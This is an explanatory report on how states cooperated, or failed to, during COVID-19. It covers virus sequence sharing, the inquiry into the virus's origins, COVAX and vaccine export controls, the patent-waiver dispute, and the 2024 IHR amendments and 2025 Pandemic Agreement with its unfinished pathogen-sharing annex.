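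Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by the first days of January 2020, but the government had ordered them not to publish without permission. Despite this order, Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, let an Australian colleague post his team's sequence online on 11 January, the first to become public. The next day officials closed his laboratory for "rectification". By 13 January the WHO had published instructions for a test developed in Berlin, and the American company Moderna and its government partners had chosen a vaccine design. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March.

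Laboratories worldwide then shared coronavirus sequences, mainly through GISAID, a database that scientists had set up in 2008 for influenza. It held a million of them by April 2021 and about ten million a year later. Researchers used the sequences to spot new variants, including Omicron, and to check whether vaccines still matched the virus.

GISAID succeeded partly because its terms addressed a fear among scientists in poorer countries, who had often seen foreign teams publish first using their data. GISAID requires users to identify themselves, credit the laboratory that supplied a sequence and try to collaborate with it. Uploading a sequence also took little effort, and scientists could usually do it without asking a minister. But a few rich countries contributed most of the data, and researchers complained that GISAID's managers cut off users without explanation. GISAID also gave contributors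 no claim on the vaccines that companies developed with their data, a grievance that later dominated the negotiations on pathogen sharing.

### The search for the origin of the virus

China's government shared much less about where the virus came from. In May 2020 the WHO's member states asked it to help find the source. The WHO needed China's permission to send a team, and the two sides spent months negotiating the terms.

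The WHO and China agreed on a joint study by 17 Chinese and 17 international experts. Chinese scientists would do most of the initial research, and both groups would have to approve the final report. The foreign experts arrived in Wuhan on 14 January 2021, a year after the outbreak, and spent the first two of their four weeks in quarantine. They visited the Huanan market, where many of the earliest known patients had worked or shopped, and spent about three and a half hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied related coronaviruses.

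The team asked for anonymised individual records of 174 people who had fallen ill in December 2019. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said it received only a summary. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, said that the foreign experts had been able to see the data in Wuhan but that Chinese law prevented them from taking copies. Without the records, the foreign experts could not independently check whether the Chinese researchers had missed earlier cases or links between patients.

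The joint report, published in March 2021, rated spread to humans through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely", direct spread from bats "possible to likely", spread through frozen food "possible" and a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". Tedros said on the day of its release that the team had not investigated the laboratory hypothesis thoroughly enough, and 14 governments issued a joint statement criticising the team's lack of access. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international experts, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had agreed to mention a laboratory accident only if the report recommended no specific studies of it.

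In July 2021 the WHO proposed a second phase of its search for the virus's origins, which would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China refused. A Chinese vice-minister of health said that the plan showed arrogance towards science, and Chinese officials have since maintained that China has shared what it had and that the search should move elsewhere. The WHO set up a permanent Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO) that autumn, but it had no power to demand evidence either.

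Some evidence came out by accident. In early 2023 Chinese researchers uploaded genetic data from swabs they had taken at the Huanan market three years earlier. The French biologist Florence Débarre noticed the files on the GISAID database. She and her colleagues found that some of the swabs that had tested positive for the virus also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. This shows that susceptible animals were at the market, but not that any of them was infected. The files disappeared from view soon after the group contacted the Chinese researchers. Tedros said that China should have shared the data three years earlier.

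SAGO's assessment, published in June 2025, concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested a spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. SAGO could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the information it needed. The WHO had asked China for hundreds of viral sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and records of research and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. SAGO's members did not all agree. One resigned shortly before publication, and three others asked to have their names removed. Tedros said that all hypotheses remained open.

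Nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and nobody has shown that a laboratory in Wuhan held the virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak. China's refusal to share records does not settle where the virus came from, because a government can withhold records that are incriminating or embarrassing, or refuse on principle to let foreigners audit it. If the virus did come from an animal, inspection by consent also worked against China, because the government's control over what investigators saw made it impossible for them to clear its laboratories.

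### Bad rules, or good rules that nobody applied?

The WHO asked a committee of outside experts, led by Lothar Wieler, then head of Germany's public health institute, to review how the IHR had worked. The IHR Review Committee reported in the spring of 2021 that most of the text was sound, and it mainly blamed states for failing to apply the rules. Many governments had never written their IHR duties into national law, and officials at the National IHR Focal Points often lacked the authority to pass on bad news quickly. The committee recommended some changes, including an intermediate level of alert below a PHEIC, and proposed that states regularly review one another's preparedness, as they already do with human rights at the UN.

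In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, an earlier committee had similarly concluded that the treaty was adequate but states had not implemented it. Finding the same problem in two emergencies makes it harder to separate bad compliance from bad rules. The IHR gave governments little reward for reporting early and no penalty for ignoring the WHO's advice, and those incentives are part of the rules. Wieler's committee partly conceded this by listing the lack of any strong mechanism for holding states to account among the treaty's main weaknesses.

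The Independent Panel went further. It thought the IHR slowed the WHO down, and wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators to any country at short notice. States amended the IHR in 2024 but did not give the WHO a right to enter a country without that country's consent.

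## Were vaccines and medical supplies shared between countries?

Scientists, companies and regulators worked well together across borders on COVID-19 vaccines, but governments did much worse at dividing up the doses. Companies usually need a decade or more to develop a vaccine. A British hospital gave the first COVID-19 vaccine injection outside a clinical trial on 8 December 2020, eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Scientists and companies from different countries developed several of the vaccines together. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, regulators in Europe, the United States and Canada also shared data while they reviewed the results.

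### Paying before anyone knew what would work

A company normally waits for good trial results before it builds a vaccine factory, because most candidates fail. If a factory costs $500 million and the vaccine has a one-in-four chance of success, a company that builds early will probably waste its money. If a government pays for the factory, or for doses in advance, the company can build during the trials and have stock ready when they end.

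The American government did this on the largest scale. In May 2020 its health and defence departments launched Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to produce 300 million vaccine doses, with the first ready by January 2021. The programme had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. It backed six vaccines using different technologies, so that one failure would not ruin the whole effort. Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* describes how the programme paid for research, extra manufacturing capacity and advance purchases.

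Companies saved time by overlapping trial phases that normally run one after another, and some ran animal and human studies at the same time. They still tested each vaccine on a small group before starting large trials. The first two vaccines that American regulators authorised, from Pfizer and Moderna, were about 95% effective in the large trials. Production was slower, and by the end of January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they had agreed to supply by the end of March. GAO found that factories were short of capacity and trained staff, and that one manufacturer was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for materials that had taken a week to arrive before the pandemic.

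Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* that developing and delivering the vaccines cost $79.4 billion worldwide up to December 2021. Advance purchases made up more than half of that, at $42.7 billion.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) tried to attach conditions to such money, asking developers to supply poorer countries on fair terms. It was founded in 2017, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, to pay for vaccines against diseases that offered companies little profit. Halabi, Gostin and colleagues (2023), in *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI)*, read 28 of its agreements and found that small biotechnology firms and universities accepted much better terms than large companies did. CEPI's clearest success was the vaccine from Oxford University and AstraZeneca.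 AstraZeneca promised early on to sell it without profit, largely because the university and its supporters insisted. But CEPI could do little when a government had signed its own contract for the same vaccine. *Which roads lead to access?*, a comparison of how different vaccines reached the market, concludes that such contracts and other legal claims by governments limited what CEPI's conditions achieved.

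### How many lives the vaccines saved

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) gives the most widely cited estimate of how many deaths the vaccines prevented. It compares simulations of the epidemic with and without vaccines in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. The model estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in the first year when fitted to excess deaths, and 14.4 million when fitted to officially reported COVID-19 deaths.

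Later estimates have been far lower. A study led by John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, estimated in July 2025 that vaccines saved 2.5 million lives between 2020 and 2024, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. That is one life for every 5,400 doses, and 90% of the people saved were 60 or older. *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*, an article republished by the HIV patients' group EATG, gives a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. Sevilla and colleagues estimated 4.1 million in 2024. Benjamin and colleagues attribute that low figure mainly to its reliance on reported cases, which miss many infections in poor countries.

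Most of the disagreement is about a few inputs. Leaving aside the people whom vaccines protected indirectly by slowing the spread, the number of lives saved in an age group is roughly:

lives saved = V × a × f × e

V is the number of vaccinated people, a is the share who would otherwise have caught the virus, f is the share of infected people who die, and e is the vaccine's protection against death. Suppose a million people in their seventies are vaccinated, half of them would otherwise have caught the virus, and the vaccine prevents 90% of deaths. The vaccine saves 13,500 lives if the virus kills 3% of those it infects, and 4,500 if it kills 1%.

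Ioannidis told EATG's source that researchers in 2021 had overestimated the vaccines' effectiveness, underestimated how fast protection faded and used less credible fatality rates. Owusu-Boaitey, Böttcher and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement between seroprevalence- and model-based estimates of COVID-19 burden*, defend the higher fatality rates. They calculate that the choice of rate alone can change the estimated number of lives saved about tenfold. They argue that the low rates come from antibody surveys that did not sample the population at random, and from countries that failed to record many deaths. They note that in the United States and Mexico, COVID-19 had killed a larger share of all children than one set of low rates predicted for infected children, even before most children had caught the virus. Those rates must therefore be too low, at least for children.

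Watson and colleagues' estimate has a different weakness. They assumed that without vaccines people would have mixed as much as they did in 2021, when many were mixing more because they had been vaccinated. For high-income countries, the model implies 8 million deaths in one year on top of the 2.5 million excess deaths they had suffered since the pandemic began. Governments would surely have closed schools and restaurants again long before that. So 19.8 million is best read as the number of people who would have died if countries had reopened without vaccines. If countries had been more cautious, fewer people would have died, but probably still well over 2.5 million.

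On any of these estimates, the vaccines were worth far more than they cost. Benjamin and colleagues used Watson's model and valued the benefits at between $6.4 trillion and $64 trillion, depending on how they priced a life. Even an eighth of the lower figure would be about ten times the cost.

### How COVAX was supposed to work

In April 2020 the WHO and its partners launched a joint effort to develop and share tests, treatments and vaccines. Its vaccine arm, COVAX, was a scheme for buying vaccines jointly. CEPI invested in candidate vaccines, Gavi (an alliance that finances vaccination in poor countries) raised money and signed purchase contracts, the WHO set the rules for sharing, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, handled deliveries.

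Richer countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for most of the doses for 92 poorer countries. Those poorer countries had to prepare a national vaccination plan and agree to protect manufacturers from lawsuits over side effects. Under the WHO's allocation plan, all participants would receive doses at the same rate, in proportion to population, until each could vaccinate 20% of its people. That would cover health workers and most of those at highest risk. After that, countries facing the greatest danger would get doses first. Some ethicists objected that proportional shares would send vaccines to countries with hardly any infections while hospitals in other countries were full, but governments found such shares easier to accept.

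COVAX offered rich countries a kind of insurance. If each candidate has a probability p of success, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n candidates works is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each vaccine candidate has a one in three chance of working. A country that relies on a single candidate has a 33% chance of getting a vaccine that works, while a country with a share in nine has a 97% chance. But a government that can afford contracts with six companies already has a 91% chance without COVAX. The real candidates were less independent than this assumes, since most of them targeted the same part of the virus. For the United States or Britain, joining would have added a little safety, but they would have lost their priority access to doses. Ghana had far more to gain because it could not afford six contracts.

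Most rich governments joined COVAX, but they also bought directly from manufacturers, and few bought many doses through COVAX. According to Halabi and colleagues, American contracts covered more than a billion doses by March 2021, for a population of about 330 million. COVAX had raised only about $2.4 billion for the poorer countries by the end of 2020, so it signed many of its contracts later and waited behind earlier customers. Some rich countries also drew on its small early supply. Canada, which had ordered enough vaccine for its population several times over, accepted an allocation from COVAX in February 2021.

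### What COVAX delivered

The first COVAX shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, eleven weeks after vaccination started in Britain. COVAX had planned to distribute 2 billion doses by the end of that year, but in September it lowered its forecast to about 1.4 billion.

| Date | Doses that COVAX had shipped |
|---|---|
| Early December 2021 | 617 million |
| 15 January 2022 | About 1.1 billion |
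| 15 September 2022 | 1.72 billion |
| 2 October 2023 | 1.97 billion |

Nearly half of the doses shipped by mid-January 2022 had left in the previous six weeks, too late for the Delta variant's wave of infections in mid-2021. Watson and colleagues also blame manufacturers that broke their contracts with COVAX, and doses that arrived without warning and close to expiry.

At the end of 2021, 70.4% of people in high-income countries and 72.5% in upper-middle-income countries had completed a first course of vaccination, compared with 3.99% in low-income countries. By May 2023, the low-income share had risen to 27%, according to the COVID-19 Vaccine Delivery Partnership (2023), an international body that helped countries use their doses. The world average was then 66%.

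Supply was no longer the main obstacle by then. Poorer countries had indicated they would need nearly 550 million doses from COVAX in 2023, but Gavi (2023) told its board that they had requested only 120 million. Many people had already caught the virus, the Omicron variant was milder, and health workers had other diseases to deal with. COVAX closed at the end of 2023 with billions of dollars unspent, according to Down To Earth's *COVID vaccines pillar COVAX to wind down by year-end*. Of its 1.97 billion doses, 1.76 billion had gone to 87 lower-income participants. Gavi credits those doses with preventing 2.7 million deaths by the end of 2022. That is more than Ioannidis's central estimate for the whole world, so the two figures cannot both be right.

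Watson and colleagues estimated that about 157,000 more people would have survived if every poorer country in COVAX had vaccinated 20% of its eligible population by December 2021. If every country had reached the WHO's target of 40%, the figure would have been about 600,000. Both scenarios assume extra doses for poor countries without taking any from other countries.

*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) estimates that sharing the same total supply of doses equally from the start would have prevented 1.3 million deaths worldwide by the end of 2021. In the model, deaths fell by 39% in low-income countries but rose by 22% in high-income ones. Rich countries could have avoided the extra deaths by lifting restrictions more slowly, though longer restrictions would have been a burden too.

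Governments donated doses, but often for diplomatic reasons. China sold and gave vaccines mainly to countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. India, Russia and the United States increased their donations partly in response. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences found that donations did not correspond to case numbers or population size.

### Export bans on masks and vaccines

Governments were keeping scarce medical supplies at home even before there were vaccines. By late April 2020, the World Trade Organization (WTO) counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports of medical goods, most often masks, gloves and other protective equipment. Governments had lifted more than half of their pandemic export restrictions by October 2021, but dozens remained.

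Trade law did little to prevent export restrictions. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade generally forbids export bans, but Article XI lets countries impose them temporarily to relieve a critical shortage of essential products. Another exception covers measures necessary to protect human life or health. A government facing a pandemic could usually claim one or the other. WTO members were supposed to report their restrictions, but by late April 2020 only 13 had done so, counting the EU as one. Countries complied about as poorly with their duty to tell the WHO about travel restrictions.

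In early March 2020 Germany and France restricted exports of masks, even to Italy, then the worst-hit country in Europe. The European Commission persuaded them to let supplies move within the EU by controlling exports from the bloc as a whole. Until late May, companies needed a permit to sell protective equipment outside the EU.

The EU placed similar controls on vaccine exports in January 2021, after AstraZeneca announced that it would deliver far fewer doses than the EU had expected. The EU exempted deliveries to COVAX and to poorer countries. In March Italy blocked 250,000 doses bound for Australia, but the EU approved nearly all other requests and exported more than a billion doses before the controls ended in December. This restraint was partly in the EU's own interest. Pfizer said that its vaccine needed 280 components from 19 countries, so a European export ban could have led other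 countries to impose bans that stopped production in Europe.

India's restrictions did much more damage to COVAX. The Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, made the AstraZeneca vaccine under licence, and COVAX had counted on it for most of its early doses. In late March 2021, the Indian government stopped nearly all large exports, and deliveries to COVAX did not resume until late November. The decision is hard to condemn, because India was entering one of the deadliest waves of the pandemic and fewer than one in a hundred Indians had received two doses. The larger mistake was to make so much of the world's supply depend on one country.

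The United States had little need for a formal export ban because its contracts gave it first claim on most of the doses made in the country. It also used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require suppliers to fill certain orders first. According to GAO, officials had applied it to 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies by December 2020. Foreign manufacturers then had to wait longer for American filters and other equipment. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute publicly asked President Biden to lift what he called an embargo on raw materials.

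### Patents or know-how?

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend much of its treaty on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, for anything that helped prevent or treat COVID-19. The proposal covered patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets, and would have lasted until most of the world was immune. More than 100 countries eventually supported it. The EU, Britain and Switzerland, which have large pharmaceutical industries, opposed it. The United States also opposed it until May 2021, when the Biden administration said it would support a waiver for vaccines.

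The WTO decides by consensus, so it took until June 2022 to agree on something much narrower. For five years, developing countries may let a local company make a patented COVID-19 vaccine without the owner's consent. TRIPS already allowed this in an emergency, but mainly to supply the home market. The decision lets the company export as much as it likes. It covers only vaccines, and members later failed to agree on extending it to tests and treatments. No government is known to have used it. By June 2022 the world had more vaccine than it could use, and the Serum Institute had already cut production for lack of orders.

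Supporters of the original proposal argued that companies were using rights to publicly funded inventions to keep production low and prices high. *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*, a review of the first year of distribution, suggests that the American government had funded enough of Moderna's vaccine to justify using its legal power to license the invention to others. The total public contribution is less clear. *More Pain, More Gain!*, an article on the industry's role, counts $5.9 billion of research money up to March 2021, about 98% of it public. Benjamin and colleagues, who include manufacturing as well as research but leave out advance purchases, estimate that companies invested $14.1 billion and governments and charities $13.2 billion.

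Pharmaceutical companies replied that patents were not holding production back. A patent describes an invention, but a manufacturer also needs to know how to mix, purify and test it at scale. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, yet no rival brought a copy to market. *Rethinking Innovation in Drugs* notes that the company refused to share its technology with a centre in South Africa that was trying to teach manufacturers in poorer countries to make mRNA vaccines. Scientists there produced a small laboratory batch from published information in early 2022, but they were still far from mass production.

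The evidence therefore suggests that a lack of know-how limited production more than patents did in 2021, along with the shortages of equipment and trained staff that GAO documented. But the companies still bear some responsibility, because they controlled the know-how. AstraZeneca taught the Serum Institute to make its vaccine, and the institute went on to produce more than a billion doses. A waiver could not have forced Moderna to do the same, but governments could have made it a condition of funding in 2020, when companies still needed their money. In May 2020 the WHO set up a pool for companies to share knowledge and licences, but joining was voluntary, and the leading vaccine makers stayed out.

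### Did rich countries have good reasons to go first?

Critics called the rich countries' behaviour "vaccine nationalism". One reply is that governments owe more to their own citizens than to foreigners. Citizens' taxes paid for the vaccines, and citizens can vote out a government that sends doses abroad while people at home are dying.

Few ethicists entirely reject the idea that a government has a special duty to its own residents, but that duty has limits. In 2021 a group led by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel proposed that a government could keep doses until COVID-19 was no more dangerous to its residents than a bad flu season, and should then share the rest. Britain could vaccinate its own pensioners first under this proposal, but had a much weaker case for vaccinating healthy twenty-year-olds while nurses in Malawi went without. Modelling by Moore and colleagues suggests that the timing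 of sharing matters a great deal. Sharing saved many lives in the model if rich countries started once they had offered two doses to everyone over 65. Most of that benefit was lost if they waited until they had reached everyone over 40, because the virus had already spread through the countries waiting for doses.

The other defence is that early purchases created the supply. Without American and European money, companies would have built factories later and everyone, including the poor, would have waited longer. This is largely true, and it is a good reason not to regret the contracts. But governments could have paid the same sums and promised part of the output to COVAX from the beginning, instead of reserving so many of the first doses for themselves. The negotiators of the later Pandemic Agreement took up this idea.

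Rich countries could have afforded to share vaccines. By Benjamin and colleagues' more conservative method, the health benefits of the vaccines to high-income countries alone were worth about $3.7 trillion, more than 40 times what the world spent on them. But more money would not have produced many more doses in early 2021. A government that shared its doses then would have had to make some of its own citizens wait, and money could not have compensated those who died while waiting.

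### Why sharing failed when lockdowns had spread so fast

A government that closed its schools in March 2020 expected to protect its own people whatever other governments did, and the closures took nothing away from its neighbours. In early 2021, however, every vaccine dose sent abroad was a dose that someone at home did not get. For a country deciding alone, preventing new variants and imported infections was a weak reason to donate, although some politicians argued that these benefits would make up for the doses given away. *Optimal COVID-19 Vaccine Sharing Between Two Nations* models two similar countries with heavy travel between them, only one of which makes a vaccine. With the settings used in the paper, the producer had the fewest deaths of its own if it reduced travel and kept every dose until it had vaccinated its whole population.

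The timing of the donations supports this explanation. Rich countries gave little while vaccines were scarce, although their leaders had been calling vaccines a global public good since the spring of 2020. They gave hundreds of millions of doses once they had more than they could use. Genetic sequences were easier to share from the start, because a laboratory that publishes one still has it. Goodwill and public promises changed little while sharing meant a loss for the giver. A state that restrains its AI developers while its rivals carry on would also give up something it values, so its position is closer to that of a vaccine donor in early 2021 than to that of a government closing its schools.

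## What rules did states agree on after the pandemic?

Governments amended the International Health Regulations (IHR) in June 2024, and the amendments have bound most countries since 19 September 2025. In May 2025, governments adopted a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which covers outbreak preparation and vaccine sharing. No country can sign it yet because negotiators have not finished one of its annexes.

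### What changed in the IHR

The United States, which opposed the idea of a new pandemic treaty, started the revision in January 2022 by proposing a package of amendments to the IHR. More than 300 proposals followed, and states adopted only a fraction of them, by consensus, on 1 June 2024.

The most visible change is a new level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". This is a PHEIC over a communicable disease that is spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems, and seriously disrupting their societies or economies. Each of these conditions can be either present or highly likely. The disease must also require rapid international action that goes beyond health ministries. The Director-General declares a pandemic emergency by the same procedure as a PHEIC.

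States put the new level, a "pandemic emergency", above the PHEIC. The Emergency Committee had lacked a level below the PHEIC in January 2020, but states considered and rejected an "early action alert" that would have provided one. The WHO's recommendations remain advisory even in a pandemic emergency. The new level will matter most as the trigger for the vaccine-sharing terms of the Pandemic Agreement, once those are in force.

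The amendments also require every state to have a National IHR Authority to coordinate its ministries, because officials at the existing focal points often lacked the standing to do so. Health certificates can be digital, but officials must be able to confirm that they are genuine. The WHO must assess which medical products countries need in an emergency and publish the results. Developing countries asked for a new fund but got a "coordinating financial mechanism" that helps them find money from existing donors.

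The article on travel restrictions, which many governments had disregarded, hardly changed. The Director-General may now help arrange talks between a state that closes its border and a state harmed by the closure. A government still has 48 hours after closing its border to explain why, and still faces no penalty if it doesn't.

The amendments also created a committee of all the states bound by the IHR, which must meet at least once every two years. The United States and the European Union had wanted a body that would press states to comply, but the committee is closer to the forum for mutual help that African governments preferred. Under Article 54 bis it is "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and must work in a "non-punitive" way. Its members can compare experiences, discuss why countries struggle to meet particular duties and settle the terms of the financial mechanism. The article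 gives them no power to inspect a country, rule that it has broken the treaty or punish it.

The committee's first meeting was due to run from 31 August to 2 September 2026. In *Draft ToR of IHR Implementation Committee Risks Compromising States Parties' Oversight*, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026) criticised the draft rules circulated beforehand. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that usually sides with developing countries. The draft covered what states do but not what the WHO does, and the committee's chair and vice-chair would choose its technical advisers with help from WHO staff. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar also complained that the WHO had declared a PHEIC over Ebola without publishing the new assessment of medical products.

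Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR) bind every party that does not reject them within ten months of being notified. Eleven states rejected the amendments agreed after the pandemic: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said that they needed their parliaments' approval first and would withdraw the rejection once they had it. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political reasons, mainly a belief that the IHR interfere with national sovereignty. The United States had proposed amending the treaty but rejected the amendments, and is therefore not bound by them. The amendments created the "pandemic emergency" level of alert, so states that still reject them will not have accepted that level if the Director-General declares such an emergency.

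### How strong is the Pandemic Agreement?

WHO members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a new pandemic agreement, and the negotiations took more than three years. On 19 May 2025, a committee of the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO members, approved the text by 124 votes to none, in a vote Slovakia had demanded. Eleven countries abstained, including Russia, Italy, Israel, Poland and Iran, and nearly 60 members did not vote. The full assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day.

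Countries that join the agreement will have to plan how to prevent and detect outbreaks, strengthen their health systems and drug regulators, and protect health workers. They will also set up a supply network that the WHO would coordinate. In the text WHO (2025) published with the adopting resolution, most of these duties are conditional, for example "subject to the availability of resources". The articles on buying and making medical products, which deal with the failures of 2021, are even weaker. The wording below comes from the copy in "The World and Japan" Database (2025).

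| Problem during COVID-19 | Verb in the Agreement | What governments are to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries reserved the first doses | "shall consider" | Set aside part of their purchases for countries in need |
| Governments kept purchase contracts secret | "shall endeavour, as appropriate" | Publish the relevant terms |
| Companies kept their know-how | "promote and otherwise facilitate or incentivize" | Get technology to other manufacturers, if its owner is willing |
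| Governments restricted exports | "recognize the importance" | Keep emergency trade measures targeted and temporary |
| Some countries bought far more than they needed | "should avoid" | Hold stockpiles that unnecessarily exceed expected needs |

A government that considered setting doses aside and decided against it would still comply with the treaty. A firmer duty is that each country "shall develop and implement" a policy on the conditions it attaches to public research funding, though it can largely decide what that policy contains. Governments missed the chance to set such conditions with Moderna in 2020.

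Opponents in several countries had warned that the treaty would let the WHO impose lockdowns. Negotiators responded with a clause, quoted in full in PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025), that denies the WHO any "authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national laws or policies. It lists travel bans, vaccination mandates and lockdowns among the measures the WHO cannot require. The WHO had never had these powers, but governments still went out of their way to rule them out, even after millions of deaths. A proposal for an international body that can order AI developers to stop could face similar resistance.

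The Agreement is also harder to bring into force than the IHR amendments, which bind states unless they reject them. States cannot sign the Agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts the missing annex. According to WHO (2025), it then enters into force 30 days after 60 countries have ratified it, and only for countries that have joined.

### Samples in exchange for vaccines

The missing annex would create a system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers that use the system would give something in return. African governments want to avoid a repeat of the COVID-19 pandemic, when their countries shared data promptly but were among the last to receive vaccines.

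Article 12 of the Agreement already sets the main terms. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests for the disease, as it produces them. It would donate at least 10% of its production and sell the rest of the 20% to the WHO at affordable prices. For example, a company that made 50 million doses in a month would donate at least 5 million and offer the WHO up to 5 million more for sale. The WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need.

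The timing could matter more than the percentage. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses under their American contracts. A fifth of that is about 12.7 million, enough to give more than six million health workers two doses each before COVAX had shipped any.

These terms apply only to manufacturers that choose to participate, and a company's contract with the WHO would not stop its government from banning exports, as India did in 2021. An encouraging precedent is the similar exchange that WHO members agreed on for influenza in 2011, after Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because it expected to be unable to afford the resulting vaccines. Manufacturers have since signed contracts promising the WHO roughly a tenth of their vaccine in the next influenza pandemic, but those promises are untested because no such pandemic has occurred.

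### Why the annex is late

Negotiators had postponed the details of PABS so that they could finish the rest of the main treaty. A new working group had until the May 2026 assembly to write the annex. It missed that deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the assembly gave it another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a briefing for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, attributes the delay to persistent disagreement over the core of the system.

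The main dispute is about what a user must promise before getting a pathogen's data. The Africa Group proposes a "federated" model, in which countries or regions keep control of samples and raw data. A manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before getting access. The EU proposes a "hybrid" model that would link existing laboratories and databases, keep some of them open and offer several routes to access. In December 2025, more than 80 developing countries submitted draft standard contracts. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, calls this approach "transactional" and complained that the whole agreement was being "kept hostage" by an ideological annex.

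The two sides are closer than this language suggests. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the EU as opposed to standard contracts, but Buder finds that both models include legally binding contracts. The sides disagree on whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum requirements, and on whether obligations should begin when a scientist first obtains the data or later, when a company has something to sell.

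Developing countries have a good reason to want the promise first, because once a laboratory has published a sequence, it has nothing left to bargain with. Indonesia, speaking for a group of 33 countries, told the September 2026 meeting that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to". The EU and other rich countries reply that researchers often cannot know whether their work will lead to a product, and that heavy obligations at that stage might slow them down or drive them to find the data elsewhere.

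COVID-19 supports both arguments. Moderna could start designing its vaccine at once because nobody had to sign anything to use the sequence, but for the same reason the countries that shared data had no claim on the vaccine. Users could also go around the system, because a virus soon crosses borders and one country that publishes a sequence freely can undo the bargaining power of all the others. Pakistan's answer is that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That may persuade a large company worried about lawsuits, but a company racing to make the first vaccine would probably use the sequence anyway.

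Negotiators also disagree about which pathogens to include and how soon countries must report them. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that many developed countries support a proposal to make countries notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Other governments want to assess the risk first, since a new virus found in a remote animal population may not threaten anyone yet. Some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause a smaller emergency, but would not promise medical products in return unless there was a full pandemic. One delegate from a developing country said governments could not accept any duty to share without such benefits.

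The working group met again from 2 to 13 November 2026 but did not finish the annex. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments made progress and reaffirmed their aim to have it ready for the assembly in May 2027. Under Article 12, all parts of the system must start at the same time, so governments cannot begin with the parts they agree on.

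Delay also causes problems. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador who helped lead the talks on the main treaty, returned in November to help lead these talks too. She warned that when negotiations run long, the people who understand them leave. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), she argues that a modest deal is better than none because states can build on it. Long talks are also harder on poor countries. Ethiopia's former health minister recalled that some governments sent 20 to 25 experts to the original negotiations, while an African country might send one or two.

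### The United States leaves the WHO

President Trump suspended American payments to the WHO in April 2020, accusing it of mishandling the outbreak and favouring China. In July his government gave the required year's notice that it would leave. President Biden cancelled the notice on his first day in office in January 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and told American diplomats to stop negotiating the Pandemic Agreement and the IHR amendments. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, with some American membership dues still unpaid.

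The United States had been the WHO's largest donor, giving about $1.3 billion over 2022 and 2023. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and said it would lose nearly a quarter of its staff. Other members replaced part of the lost funding. The assembly that adopted the Pandemic Agreement also raised membership dues by 20%, under a 2022 plan for dues to cover half of the core budget by about 2030. When the pandemic began, dues covered about 16% of the budget, and donors decided how the WHO could spend much of the rest. If members keep to the plan, the WHO will have less money than it expected but more freedom to decide how to spend it.

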